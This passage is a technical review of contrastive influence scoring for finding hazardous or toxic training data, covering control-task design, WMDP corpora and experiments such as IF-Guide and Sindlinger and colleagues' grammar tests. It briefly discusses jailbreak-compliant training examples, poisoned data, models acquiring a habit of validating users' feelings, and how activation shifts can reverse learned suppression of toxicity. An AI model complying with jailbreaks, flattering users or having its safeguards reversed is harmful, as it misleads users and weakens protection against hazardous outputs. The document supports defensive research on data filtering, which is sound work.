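Suppose the developer in the five-document example switches to questions from a microbiology course. The original control influences would suit a broad biology quiz, since the ecology lecture helped with it a good deal (0.65). The new questions depend less on ecology and more on the textbook:

| Document | Hazard influence | Control influence, original questions | Control influence, microbiology course | Score at λ = 1, microbiology course |
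|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar page | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Microbiology textbook | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Specialist hazard paper | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Ecology lecture | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Unrelated blog | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The textbook ranked second with the original questions but now ranks below both the grammar page and the blog. Adjusting the control weight $\lambda$ would not easily undo this, because the textbook now overtakes the grammar page only when $\lambda$ is above 3.3, compared with 0.56 before. The documents and their hazard influence have not changed, so a developer who keeps the textbook still keeps 31% of the corpus's total hazard influence.

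The specialist paper stays first, but the near control lowers its score from 0.50 to 0.35 because the paper also helps a little with microbiology. If each influence score has an independent error of 0.10, the paper's score falls from 3.5 times its error to 2.5 times. The page that contains both the paper and the ecology lecture rises from 0.05 with the original questions to 0.25, which puts it second, because the lecture now lowers its score less.

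The WMDP corpora show how one might build such a control at scale. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports 24,453 biology papers in the forget corpus and 66,360 in the retain corpus, all from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. The forget corpus includes the papers from which Li and colleagues wrote the biosecurity questions. For the retain corpus, they sampled papers across general biology, excluding the forget papers and any that matched keywords for the hazardous topics. Since both corpora consist almost entirely of scientific papers, subtracting influence on the retain corpus from influence on the forget corpus should cancel the effect of research-paper style and much of general biology.

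The keywords keep hazardous text out of the control, but they also make the control a worse match for the hazard tasks. A paper about testing a vaccine or diagnosing an infection can use much of the same vocabulary as a hazard paper. If the keywords exclude such papers, the control contains little of the benign work closest to the hazard. The influence that this work shares with the hazard tasks then stays in the score, and vaccine papers in the training corpus rank high. This prediction follows from how the developer would compute the score, but nobody appears to have tested it by ranking documents with these corpora as hazard and control tasks.

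Li and colleagues did not publish their keywords, so outsiders can't count the benign papers those keywords excluded. A list by O'Brien and colleagues gives a rough idea of how many benign papers keywords can exclude, though they made it to filter training data. They used a language model to extract 6,178 terms from the forget papers, including "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine", and flagged any document with at least two of them. On test documents from the WMDP datasets, the list flagged 98% of the hazard documents, but 42% of the documents it flagged were benign. A developer could ask a specialist to review the papers that match a keyword and return the benign ones to the control.

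The cybersecurity retain corpus is less similar to its hazardous counterpart. Li and colleagues collected it from GitHub with search terms such as "databases", "operating systems" and "web development". As a control, it would probably cancel the influence of general programming but leave documents about defensive security ranked high for removal. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) uses this corpus as the benign reference for a method that alters a model's internal activations while it runs. Accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions fell from 43.10% to 26.47%, while the MMLU average fell only from 58.90% to 58.05%. An average over dozens of subjects could easily hide a large loss in computer security.

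A control from the right field can also be too broad. If every hazard question involves virology, and the control is a biology exam that gives equal space to ten unrelated topics including virology, then virology gets only a tenth of the weight in the averaged control gradient. At $\lambda = 1$, the subtraction therefore cancels only a tenth of the influence that comes from general virology. The control has to match the hazard questions' mix of topics as well as their field. For the biosecurity questions, which cover six topics, that would mean finding benign questions for each one.

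### Pairs that differ only in the hazardous element

The most closely matched control pairs each hazard question with a benign question that differs only in the hazardous element. Sindlinger and colleagues used sentence pairs this way for grammar, so that almost everything except the property of interest cancels. In principle, the subtraction then removes ordinary prose, quizzes and general biology from the top of the ranking and leaves only documents about the hazardous element.

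Writing such a pair is much harder for knowledge than for grammar. One option is to keep the question and replace the correct answer with a wrong one. Documents that support the correct answer then still score high, including a textbook that states a fact doctors need. This is because the pair distinguishes knowing the answer from not knowing it, whether the knowledge is hazardous or benign.

A benign task can also be a question about the same procedure applied to a harmless subject. Subtracting influence on this task cancels out the influence of documents that teach the procedure in general, and keeps documents that connect it with the hazardous subject in the forget set. If most of the danger lies in the procedure, the forget set will miss the documents that teach it.

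Some hazardous tasks have no separate hazardous element that could be replaced to make a benign control. Li and colleagues avoided the most sensitive information and wrote questions about its precursors, neighbours and components. They note that cyberweapons combine several components, some of which also have benign uses. They were unsure whether unlearning chemistry would do more good than harm, and experimented only with biology and cybersecurity. Where benign and hazardous work draw on the same knowledge, a pair of single questions may contain nothing hazardous.

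Very close pairs can also reduce the comparison to a single word. Sindlinger and colleagues noticed this when they used keyword search to compare "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Germany". The contrast depended only on "France" versus "Germany", so texts that mentioned only France scored about as well as texts that mentioned both Paris and France. An influence score uses more than matching words, but the more similar the two texts are, the more the score depends on their remaining differences.

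### How much influence similar questions share

How much a control task cancels depends on how much the same documents influence different questions. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) measured this in two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. It scored 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on 40 mathematical reasoning questions and 40 factual questions per model, then correlated the document scores for every pair of questions. A correlation of 1 would mean the same documents help both questions in the same proportions, and 0 would mean the scores are unrelated.

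For the smaller model, pairs of questions about the slope of a line through two points had an average correlation of 0.32. Pairs of factual questions averaged 0.06, so a document that helped the model recall one fact usually did little to help it recall another. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learned procedures from documents that help with many similar problems.

To rule out the wording as an explanation, they wrote ten control questions for each of the two sets. These looked like the real questions but required no reasoning or recall. One states that the slope of a line is −22 and then asks for the slope. The document scores for this control had an average correlation of only 0.05 with those for the real slope questions. A similar control for hazard tasks would supply the answer in the question, so the model would not have to recall it. Subtracting this control's influence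 would remove influence that comes from wording and format but keep all influence that comes from knowledge, hazardous or not.

The controls also showed that the influence shared by linear-equation questions was mostly superficial. These questions had an average correlation of 0.16 in the larger model, but only 34 of their 190 pairs exceeded the highest correlation between a linear-equation question and any question that needed no reasoning. For slope questions, 138 of 190 pairs passed a similar test. Formatting clearly affected the correlations. Two slope questions with the same answer had a correlation of only 0.55, apparently because the model's solutions used line breaks differently. Questions asking for the chemical symbol for gold and the name of a housefly's larva had a correlation of 0.63, probably because both answers were short and in quotation marks.

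These results suggest that subtracting influence on a benign task will lower the scores of documents that teach procedures more than those of documents that state facts. If a hazard question and a benign one need the same laboratory technique, a document that teaches the technique will help with both and lose most of its score, while a document that states one specialist fact should keep its score. Biology may differ from the simple mathematics that Ruis and colleagues tested.

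The low correlation for facts does not make a factual control useless, because averaging over many questions brings out whatever they share. If every pair of questions has a correlation of $r$ and each task set contains $m$ questions, the correlation between the two average scores is

$$\frac{mr}{1+(m-1)r}$$

With $r = 0.06$ and 100 questions in each set, that gives 0.86. The two sets would then share most of the variation in their average scores, although some of this shared variation would come from formatting rather than knowledge of the field.

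### Checks before trusting a control

The hazard and control questions should share the same layout and have answers of similar length. Ruis and colleagues adjusted for answer length by dividing each question's scores by the amount of information in the answer, measured as its negative log-probability under the model.

Control tasks should also match the hazardous tasks in style. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles so that their hazard classifier would also recognise material outside journals. These rewrites made up about two thirds of the classifier's hazardous training examples but only a seventh of the benign ones. If a developer built hazard and control tasks in those proportions, lecture transcripts and exams would rank higher for removal whatever their subject. Apart from work with minimal pairs, nobody seems to have tested how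 much matching format and length improves a contrastive ranking.

The model must also be able to do both sets of tasks. If it only guesses at the benign questions, their gradient is weak evidence of which documents taught it the subject, and subtracting it mostly adds noise. Ruis and colleagues therefore used only types of reasoning in which the model answered at least 80% of 100 trial questions correctly. Sindlinger and colleagues analysed only test items that a model got right after training on the full corpus and got wrong after training without the relevant sentences. This comparison gives better evidence than an accuracy threshold that the ability came from the documents in question, but it requires another training run.

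For the WMDP biosecurity questions, 25% is too low a threshold for "above chance". O'Brien and colleagues gave three models the answer options without the questions, and the models still scored between 50% and 55%. All three got the same 405 questions (32%) right. O'Brien and colleagues removed these and kept the other 868 as a more robust set, which Quirke and colleagues later used as hazard tasks. A developer should probably screen the control questions in the same way. Otherwise, guessing from the options would help only on the control tasks, and the subtraction would lower the scores of documents that teach test-taking.

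Using several controls at once is still only a proposal. A developer could compute one contrastive score with questions from unrelated subjects, one with general biology and one with microbiology, then remove only documents that score high every time. This amounts to subtracting the largest of a document's control influences:

$$\min_k\left[I(z,\text{hazard})-\lambda I(z,\text{control}_k)\right]=I(z,\text{hazard})-\lambda\max_k I(z,\text{control}_k)$$

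With both sets of benign questions from the five-document example as controls, the specialist paper scores highest of the five at 0.35, and the grammar page is second at 0.02. But the page that combines the paper with the ecology lecture falls back to 0.05. Using several controls protects benign documents better than using one, but for the same reason it misses more hazardous passages inside benign pages.

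Comparing the top-ranked documents across controls would show how much the forget set depends on the choice of control. If two reasonable controls produce lists with few documents in common, the developer has little basis for removing either list. No published study appears to have made this comparison with benign controls. The closest example deals with random variation between training runs. *Small edits, large models* (2026) pools influence scores from five runs and accepts a document's individual rank only if it recurs in a substantial share of the runs.

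Agreement between two controls is weaker evidence than disagreement, since they could agree on the top documents simply because those documents are about biology. In experiments with image generators, *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) similarly found that attribution methods differed little at the top of their rankings. Even methods that compared images by appearance, without using the generator, retrieved plausible ones. The comparison also has to use the model that the developer cares about. When Ruis and colleagues gave their two models the same questions, the average correlation between the models' document scores was only 0.02, so a control that passes on a small model may fail on a larger one.

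The developer should also keep some questions out of the scoring and use them to test the result. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) tried this with questions about harmful behaviour, on models that become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad advice. When influence was computed from only half of the evaluation questions, the model retrained on the filtered data behaved the same on the full set as when influence was computed from all of them.

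A contrastive score should be tested on held-out benign questions from a subject closer to the hazard than the control is. Nobody seems to have tested a contrastive ranking of hazardous documents this way, but Li and colleagues' unlearning results show why the choice of subject matters. Neither the MMLU average, which fell by only 1.5 points, nor the college biology score revealed the loss in virology. When they tried to remove knowledge of law, accuracy in the neighbouring subject of jurisprudence, which they wanted to keep, dropped from 71.3% to 32.4%, but removing physics left accuracy in mathematics almost unchanged (34.6% to 33.5%).

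## Tests of whether the ranking finds the right documents

Before removing any documents, a developer can test the ranking method on a property that only certain training texts have. The developer labels those texts, ranks the corpus by influence and counts how many labelled texts come near the top. Sindlinger and colleagues appear to have run the first systematic test of this kind on pretraining data. They studied grammar and general facts, which are much easier to label than hazardous knowledge.

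### Properties with known sources

The experiments used GPT-2-style models trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. For each property, one model trained on the full corpus and another on the corpus without the labelled sentences. The second model tests whether the labels are complete. If it still learns the property, other sentences must also teach that property, and a ranking with only the labelled sentences at the top would be wrong.

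All four grammatical constructions depend on a small set of words or a rare type of sentence. They are quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars", not "There are all cars"), reflexive pronouns such as "himself", word order in questions ("Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?"), and negative polarity items (words like "anymore" that normally need a negation).

Sindlinger and colleagues ranked the training sentences for each pair of a correct and an incorrect sentence, using the contrastive score with $\lambda = 1$ and the incorrect sentence as the control. They credit this contrast to Ladhak and colleagues. To limit computation, they scored a sample of 5 million sentences with the same proportion of labelled sentences as the full corpus. They analysed only the pairs that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong.

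The table gives the results for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The last three columns show the percentage of the ten highest-ranked sentences that contained the construction, averaged over the pairs.

| Construction | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, filtered corpus | Pairs analysed | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
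| Quantifiers after "there" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Negative polarity items | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Word order in questions | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Reflexive pronouns | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

K-FAC did best on every construction, but its success ranged from 86% for quantifiers to 30% for reflexives. For reflexives, rankings from models trained on less text were considerably more precise. The result for negative polarity items is based on only 33 pairs.

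Facts were harder to trace. Each test item was a relation between two entities, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, and a training sentence counted as a hit only if it mentioned both. Because Common Corpus supported few of the facts, Sindlinger and colleagues also trained a model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. At most 35% of the top ten sentences were hits on Common Corpus, and at most 26% on Wikipedia. TrackStar did best, with K-FAC close behind.

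These figures are far better than chance. The sentences removed for all the facts together made up 0.6% of the training sentences in Common Corpus and 1.2% in Wikipedia, so ten random sentences would rarely include one about a given fact.

A forget set needs far more than ten sentences, however. The model trained on the full Common Corpus had learned 113 of the facts that the corpus supported. Sindlinger and colleagues removed 891,011 sentences to take those facts out, and the filtered model still got 61 of the facts right. The top-ten figures measure only precision, the share of the top ten that is relevant. A developer therefore also needs to know the ranking's recall, the share of all relevant documents that it finds.

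### How far to trust the scores

Some of the apparent errors may come from the test itself. On Common Corpus, the filtered model got 52 facts wrong that the full model got right, but it also got 30 right that the full model got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that filtering removed competing answers. For example, with "Warsaw" gone from the corpus, the model could more easily choose "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic.

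The same thing happened with reflexives, where the filtered model was right and the full model wrong on 103 pairs. The researchers could not explain these reversals. The two models had seen their training data in different orders, so some of the 354 pairs chosen for analysis may also reflect ordinary variation between training runs, which no ranking could trace to the labelled sentences.

The labels contain mistakes too. Sindlinger and colleagues checked two of their filters by hand on 100 candidate sentences each. The filter for word order in questions found 62% of the true examples, and 62% of the sentences it flagged were true examples. The filter for quantifiers found 78% of the true examples, and 93% of the sentences it flagged were true examples. Some sentences that counted as errors in the ranking may therefore have contained the construction, and some that counted as correct may not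 have.

The results also depend on the rule for deciding which of two sentences a model prefers. The main analysis compares their total log-probabilities, which favours the shorter sentence. When Sindlinger and colleagues divided by length instead, the set of pairs changed. K-FAC's precision rose from 30% to 46% for reflexives and fell from 51% to 28% for negative polarity items, where only eight pairs remained. The order of the three estimators stayed the same for each construction, so the comparison between estimators is more reliable than the exact percentages.

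A ranking could also score well by finding sentences that resemble the test sentence, even if the model learned nothing from them. To check, Sindlinger and colleagues compared precision on pairs the model had apparently learned from the labelled sentences with precision on other pairs. If the ranking detected only resemblance, precision should be about the same on both. Precision was higher on the learned pairs in nearly every comparison, which is evidence that the scores reflect learning. But the difference was small for reflexives and for word order in questions.

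The top-ten measure can miss large differences between rankings. One of several ways to compute K-FAC and EK-FAC scores saves work by scoring many test sentences in a single pass over the training data. On a small set of 16 pairs per construction, the rank correlation between its scores and those from the other versions was only between 0.20 and 0.75, but its precision was at most 6 percentage points below the best version's. The versions put the labelled sentences in quite different orders, but the test counts every labelled sentence as equally correct. A developer who could remove only some of the relevant documents would get different forget sets depending on the version used.

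### Subtraction and word matching

Subtraction changed little for facts, quantifiers and word order in questions, but for reflexives and negative polarity items it found many more labelled sentences than influence on either sentence in a pair alone. These pairs suit subtraction because the two sentences are nearly identical and the experimenter knows which one is correct. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that this is not normally the case outside such a test. A developer tracing hazardous knowledge would have to use control tasks that match the hazard tasks much less closely. The good results therefore support the principle of subtraction, but they do not show that it would work as well with ordinary benign questions.

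Influence scores are also worth computing only if they beat simpler methods. BM25, a standard search-engine formula, scores a text by the words it shares with a query and gives rare words more weight. Sindlinger and colleagues applied it with the same subtraction. For reflexives, all of BM25's top ten sentences contained the construction, compared with 30% for K-FAC. BM25 also equalled the best influence method on word order in questions, but did worse on quantifiers, negative polarity items and facts. Its results on facts improved substantially when they dropped the subtraction, because with it BM25 had matched only the name of the answer.

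BM25's perfect score is due in large part to how the experimenters made the labels. Their first filter for reflexives, based on the dictionary forms of words, missed too many examples, so they labelled sentences by the pronouns themselves. When BM25 compares "himself" with "herself", every other word cancels, so it searches for the kind of word that defines the label. The experimenters also labelled negative polarity items by matching words, but those sentence pairs can differ in the word "not" while the polarity item stays the same, which may explain why BM25 did less well on them.

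A test on hazardous documents could have the same bias. If a keyword list or topic classifier supplies the labels, methods that resemble it will look best, regardless of how the documents affected the model. The labels would need to come from another source, such as expert review or a retraining test.

### When an indirectly relevant text counts as an error

Most of the unlabelled sentences in K-FAC's top ten for grammar were still related to the construction. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" might help a model learn "The boy hurt himself", because the pronoun in both has to match "boy". For negative polarity items, the ranking also found sentences with a negation or a polarity item but not both.

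The same pattern was stronger for facts. For the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two entities, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. Between 4% and 9% stated the right kind of relation about another entity, such as a sentence about Germany that contained "capital of". Another 2% to 13% contained such a phrase but no relevant entity.

Calling all of these false positives would be misleading. When Sindlinger and colleagues filtered the corpus, they removed sentences that mentioned both entities, as well as sentences that mentioned only one if that entity appeared in fewer than 30,000 sentences. They did this because earlier research had found that removing joint mentions alone only partly prevents a model from learning a fact. But when they counted hits in the ranking, they accepted only joint mentions. A sentence that mentioned one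 entity could therefore be filtered out as support for a fact, yet count as an error when the ranking returned it.

However, they did not retrain a model with only the indirectly relevant sentences removed, so they have not shown that these sentences taught the model anything. Two earlier studies that they cite had different results. Misra and Mahowald (2024) removed a rare English construction, as in "a beautiful five days", from the training text and found that models still learned it from related constructions. Oba and colleagues (2024) put invented words into training text and found that models learned how to use them from direct examples but not from indirect ones.

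In a hazardous subject, the indirectly relevant documents might be textbook chapters or descriptions of common laboratory methods, which can deserve a high rank under plain influence. Reviewers could record these separately from unrelated documents, because only a high rank for an unrelated document would be clear evidence that the estimator had failed.

Direct hits often contained the same word or phrase as the test sentence. In the 5.6-billion-token model, 96% of the labelled sentences that K-FAC found for reflexives contained the same pronoun as the test sentence. For negative polarity items, 79% contained the same item, and 17% contained a different one of the same kind. A test sentence with "himself" is therefore a poor way to find training sentences with "themselves". If the same is true of hazardous knowledge, the hazard tasks must cover each part of it, because questions about one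 part may not find the documents that taught another.

### Finding unsafe examples in fine-tuning data

Grammar tests use short sentences that differ in a word or two, but an unsafe answer from a chat model can run to several paragraphs, and most of its words are harmless. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* (Pan, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason why attribution from unsafe answers can miss the training examples responsible.

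The harmless words in an unsafe answer can make a harmless training text score almost as high as an unsafe one. In a simplified case, suppose the answer has 200 words, of which 180 push the model towards fluent prose and 20 push it towards unsafe content, all with equal force. The answer's gradient is then (180, 20). A harmless training text of the same length has the gradient (200, 0), and an unsafe training text with the same mixture of words as the answer has (180, 20). If we scale every gradient to length one and ignore curvature, the harmless text scores 0.994 and the unsafe text scores 1, so even a small estimation error could reverse their order.

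Removing the neutral words from the target answer changes its gradient to (0, 20). The harmless text now scores 0 and the unsafe text 0.11. The order is clearer, but the unsafe text still scores low because most of its own gradient comes from neutral words. If the developer also removes the neutral words from the training texts, the unsafe text scores 1. Subtracting influence on harmless answers resembles removing neutral words from the target answer only, so neutral words still contribute to the training texts' gradients.

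When a model's unsafe answers were too complex to use as targets, as with jailbreaks, in which a model complies with a harmful request, Pan and colleagues at first replaced them with a small number of training examples already identified as unsafe. These examples also contain neutral words, so the latest version of the paper, *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, reduces the effect of those words in both the targets and the training texts. It reports better detection of jailbreak and gender-biased examples than the leading alternatives, most of which rely on moderation classifiers.

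The concept-based score in *Concept Influence* also specifies the unwanted property more narrowly than a whole answer does. Either approach could complement subtraction, because subtracting influence on the control tasks removes only the general content they share with the hazard tasks.

How hard it is to detect unsafe examples also depends on the other examples in the corpus. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, includes tests for toxic and biased training data. In its homogeneous setting, removing the 30 examples ranked highest by LESS, a gradient-similarity method, made the retrained model safer than removing those chosen by baseline methods, including the moderation classifier WildGuard. A corpus that also contained polite refusals of dangerous requests would be a harder test, because a refusal can share its topic and much of its wording with an unsafe answer. Harmless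 biology papers make hazardous ones hard to find for the same reason.

*Δ-Influence* (2024) uses another kind of contrast to find poisoned images, which an attacker has altered so that a classifier makes a particular mistake. It takes an image that the classifier gets wrong, transforms it to try to break its link with the poisoned training images, and computes every training image's influence before and after. Poisoned images should lose much of their influence, while the influence of clean images should change less. The transformed image serves as a closely matched control. To use this method for hazardous knowledge, the developer would need to remove only the hazardous element from a question, which is as hard as writing a matched benign question.

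### Checking predictions against retrained models

Known labels test whether the right kind of document ranks high, but not whether the score predicts what happens when a document is left out of training. Quirke and colleagues tested this directly by comparing predictions with the results of 400 retrained models. MAGIC's predictions were almost perfect, EK-FAC and TrackStar did much worse, and SOURCE fell in between, with a rank correlation of 0.387. Like MAGIC, SOURCE takes into account the course of training and not only the finished model, but it uses approximations to save computation.

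The experiment fine-tuned GPT-2 models, so the figures may not carry over to pretraining, where the corpus is much larger and the model starts without any knowledge. Even so, they suggest that a ranking can find many relevant texts while predicting poorly how much each matters. EK-FAC's correlation of only 0.257 is compatible with the 86% precision of the closely related K-FAC on quantifiers, because relevant sentences only need to score higher than the millions of unrelated ones to reach the top ten. Predicting losses also requires estimating the size of each effect correctly.

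The best estimator also depends on the test. EK-FAC predicted losses better than TrackStar, and K-FAC beat TrackStar on all four grammatical constructions, but TrackStar was slightly better at finding sentences about facts. Hazardous knowledge includes both facts and procedures, so these results don't show which estimator a developer should use. MAGIC would be the obvious candidate for a small trial, but Sindlinger and colleagues did not test it.

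### Capabilities without an answer key

Sindlinger and colleagues chose properties that a filter could isolate and that particular training examples could plausibly teach. A hazardous capability may meet neither condition. It can depend on research papers, textbooks and web pages that are dangerous only in combination, and nobody has a complete list of the documents that teach it.

Without such a list, a developer can still estimate precision by asking experts to review the top of the ranking. Recall is much harder to estimate. Experts could review a random sample of the remaining documents, but if only one document in a million were relevant, a sample of 10,000 would have about a 1% chance of including any. Reviewers would also struggle to recognise a document that contributes only in combination with others.

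One test is to plant documents with known content in the corpus and check whether the ranking finds them. A ranking that passes may still fail to find the right documents in ordinary training data. In an Alignment Forum post, *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, attribution methods worked on a test set that mixed benign data with examples known to cause misaligned behaviour. But for most of the behaviours that a model had picked up from its ordinary fine-tuning data, filtering with the same methods did no better than filtering at random.

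One of these behaviours was telling users that their feelings are valid. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern", yet removing 10% of the documents, chosen by their attribution scores, did not make the model say it less often. Many of the behaviours also appeared in models fine-tuned on a narrow part of the data, such as coding problems alone, so they probably did not depend on any small group of documents. Specialist hazardous facts may be more concentrated in a few documents than a conversational habit is, but experiments with planted documents cannot test this, because the experimenter decides how concentrated the planted knowledge is.

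## Experiments that remove or suppress the selected data

A ranking is of little use if the model keeps the capability after the top-ranked documents are removed, even if they are the right kind of document. Coalson and colleagues have run the fullest retraining test of a contrastive score on pretraining data, with the goal of making models write less toxic text. Toxicity is easier to study than hazardous knowledge because even a small model learns it and a classifier can grade thousands of outputs.

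### Removing toxic documents

The researchers first tested plain influence. They trained Pythia-160M, an open model with 160 million parameters, on a billion tokens of web pages. They replaced the hazard questions with RealToxicityPrompts, a public set of prompts with continuations, and kept only the pairs whose continuations the Detoxify classifier rated as toxic. The model's own continuations were too rarely toxic, and too similar to each other, to use. They then removed the documents with the highest influence scores and retrained the model from scratch.

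Removing up to 10% of the documents lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered it by 33%, but also raised perplexity by 21% and reduced accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage by 13%. Coalson and colleagues concluded that plain influence identified the sources of toxicity poorly, and that selecting documents by it removed text the model needed for ordinary writing. They did not report removing a random half for comparison, so some of the damage may come from having less training text.

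### From documents to penalised tokens

They next developed IF-Guide, which starts from the contrastive score with $\lambda = 1$. It averages the toxic gradient over about 20,000 examples and the non-toxic gradient over about 64,000. It scores every token separately and treats the top 1% of tokens in the corpus as candidates.

Some candidates are flukes, such as a single token with a very high score in a harmless page. To avoid these, Coalson and colleagues rank documents by the number of candidates they contain and the sum of those candidates' scores. They rescale both quantities to lie between 0 and 1 and combine them with a harmonic mean, which is low whenever either quantity is low. A document with values of 0.01 and 0.50 gets about 0.02, while a document with 0.30 for both gets 0.30. They then go down the ranking, selecting each candidate and the tokens immediately before and after it,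 until they have selected 2% of the corpus.

The chosen tokens stay in the text, but the model incurs a penalty for predicting them. If $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives to token $j$, and $T$ is the set of chosen tokens, the training loss is

$$-\sum_{j\notin T}\log p_j+\gamma\sum_{j\in T}\log p_j$$

At $\gamma = 0$ the model reads the chosen tokens as context but does not learn to predict them, which comes closest to removing them. At $\gamma = 1$, the value Coalson and colleagues use, training reverses the sign of each chosen token's gradient without changing its size, which makes the token less likely.

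The outcome measure was the number of test prompts for which Detoxify rated at least one of 25 generated continuations as toxic. The baseline method used Detoxify to find toxic training examples and replaced them with clean text.

| Model | Training | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity | Last-word accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Ordinary | 56.0% | 25.84 | 45.0% |
| Pythia-160M | Classifier filtering | 30.4% | 25.63 | 44.0% |
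| Pythia-160M | IF-Guide | 5.4% | 26.77 | 43.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Ordinary | 59.3% | 17.83 | 50.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Classifier filtering | 35.0% | 17.74 | 49.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | IF-Guide | 8.5% | 23.01 | 44.5% |

IF-Guide reduced toxicity far more than classifier filtering did. It raised perplexity by 4% in the smaller model and by 29% in the billion-parameter model, compared with the 21% rise that was a drawback of plain removal. Coalson and colleagues consider the increase in perplexity acceptable by the standards of earlier detoxification work, and think it was greater in the larger models because a billion tokens is little text for them. When they instead applied the penalty to already trained models, for up to 800 million tokens of further training, the share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell by a factor of between 3.9 and 8.3, and perplexity rose by at most 0.5%.

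Detoxify picked the toxic examples, filtered the baseline's training data and graded the outputs, so a model could have learned to avoid only the kinds of toxicity that Detoxify recognises. Coalson and colleagues also graded the outputs with a second classifier, which specialises in implicit toxicity such as stereotypes. For a billion-parameter Pythia model, IF-Guide lowered the share of outputs rated toxic from 56.3% to 23.0% with this classifier, compared with 59.1% to 6.5% with Detoxify. IF-Guide still beat every baseline on the second classifier, but by a smaller margin.

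### How much the subtraction contributed

These results do not show how much of the improvement came from subtracting non-toxic influence, because Coalson and colleagues changed the score, the unit of selection, the ranking of documents and the training objective between the failed removal and the successful method. They added the penalty because they had found that removal was not enough, reasoning that a model can still learn from whatever toxic text remains.

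The paper's appendix varies parts of the method one at a time on a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. Ordinary training gave a toxic continuation for 57.5% of prompts, and the full method for about 9%. With no penalty ($\gamma = 0$) the figure was 26%, so nearly two thirds of the reduction came from leaving the chosen tokens out of the loss. Perplexity stayed the same as with ordinary training. This is encouraging for a developer who wants to remove data without training against it.

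Other settings mattered as much as the penalty. Without the neighbouring tokens, the figure was 43%, and with two neighbours on each side it was 45%. Coalson and colleagues suggest that the wider window takes in too much benign text. When they raised the penalty above 1, training broke down and the models repeated tokens endlessly. They could find settings that worked because they could measure toxicity easily and automatically in every trial. A developer removing hazardous knowledge would find it harder to tune so many settings, especially if each trial required a large model.

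Coalson and colleagues report, without giving figures, that simply taking the tokens with the highest contrastive scores was ineffective in preliminary experiments, so by their account subtraction was not enough by itself. None of the variations leaves out the subtraction, and nobody has tested whether it was necessary. That would take one more run of the whole method with the toxic gradient alone, keeping the same token scores, document ranking, 2% limit and penalty.

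A model trained with the penalty also differs from one that never learned to produce the unwanted text. Coalson and colleagues computed a "toxicity direction" by subtracting a model's average internal activations on non-toxic prompts from its average on toxic prompts. When they shifted the penalised model's activations backwards along this direction, its measured toxicity rose to the maximum. They infer that the model had learned, at least in part, to suppress toxicity. However, its intermediate layers gave toxic words an average probability of at most 0.004, so the model did not seem to form the ordinary model's toxic predictions there and remove them later. Suppressing hazardous knowledge would be a weaker safeguard than keeping it out of the model if someone could reverse the suppression.

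### New text and cheaper methods

The same choice of tokens worked for several models. When Coalson and colleagues scored the corpus with one model and trained another, the share of prompts with a toxic continuation changed by at most 4.5 percentage points. But every from-scratch training run used the same billion tokens, and Matlin and colleagues object that the results therefore do not show whether the property behind the scores carries over to a held-out corpus. A developer whose corpus keeps growing must either score each new document or turn the scores into a rule, such as a classifier trained on the selected passages, and then test the rule on text not used to make it.

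They also ask whether influence scores would still beat a low-compute classifier of single tokens if the comparison included the compute needed to calculate the scores. They propose adding up the compute used for scoring, trial runs and training, then giving the lower-compute methods the same total, which they could use to train on more text. The baseline in the table is weaker than such a classifier because it replaces whole training examples. The version of IF-Guide without a penalty beat this baseline by 26% to 33% on the 410-million-parameter model, but it still had the advantage of selecting single tokens. Coalson and colleagues accept that scoring takes too much compute for commercial models and suggest scoring only a promising part of the corpus, which some other filter would have to find first.

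Even a perfect result on toxicity would not show that the method works on hazardous subjects. Toxicity often lies in a few words that a model can write well without. A document about a hazardous subject may share most of its content with benign science, so subtracting the influence on benign tasks has to separate material that overlaps far more.

### Removing biosecurity text from a fine-tuning mix

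Quirke and colleagues tested removal on hazardous knowledge itself, though in fine-tuning. They started with a 7-billion-parameter model that O'Brien and colleagues had pretrained on heavily filtered text, and fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens. The WMDP forget data made up 85% of these tokens, and the other 15% came from the data O'Brien and colleagues used in the last stage of pretraining. They used MAGIC to score each token by its influence on the robust set of biosecurity questions.

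They then removed the 10% of tokens with the highest scores and retrained. The loss on the evaluation rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%. The ranking clearly identified tokens that mattered more than average, but removing them had only a small effect on the capability. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a rise of 0.062 means the probability of the correct answer fell by about 6% on average, for example from 40% to 37.6%. Such a change would often leave the model's choice of answer the same.

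Most of the mix was hazard-proxy text, and removing 10% of the mix at random took away about a tenth of that text, yet the loss barely changed. The model evidently learned nearly the same things from the remaining papers. With that much repetition, a forget set has to be very well chosen or very large to have much effect.

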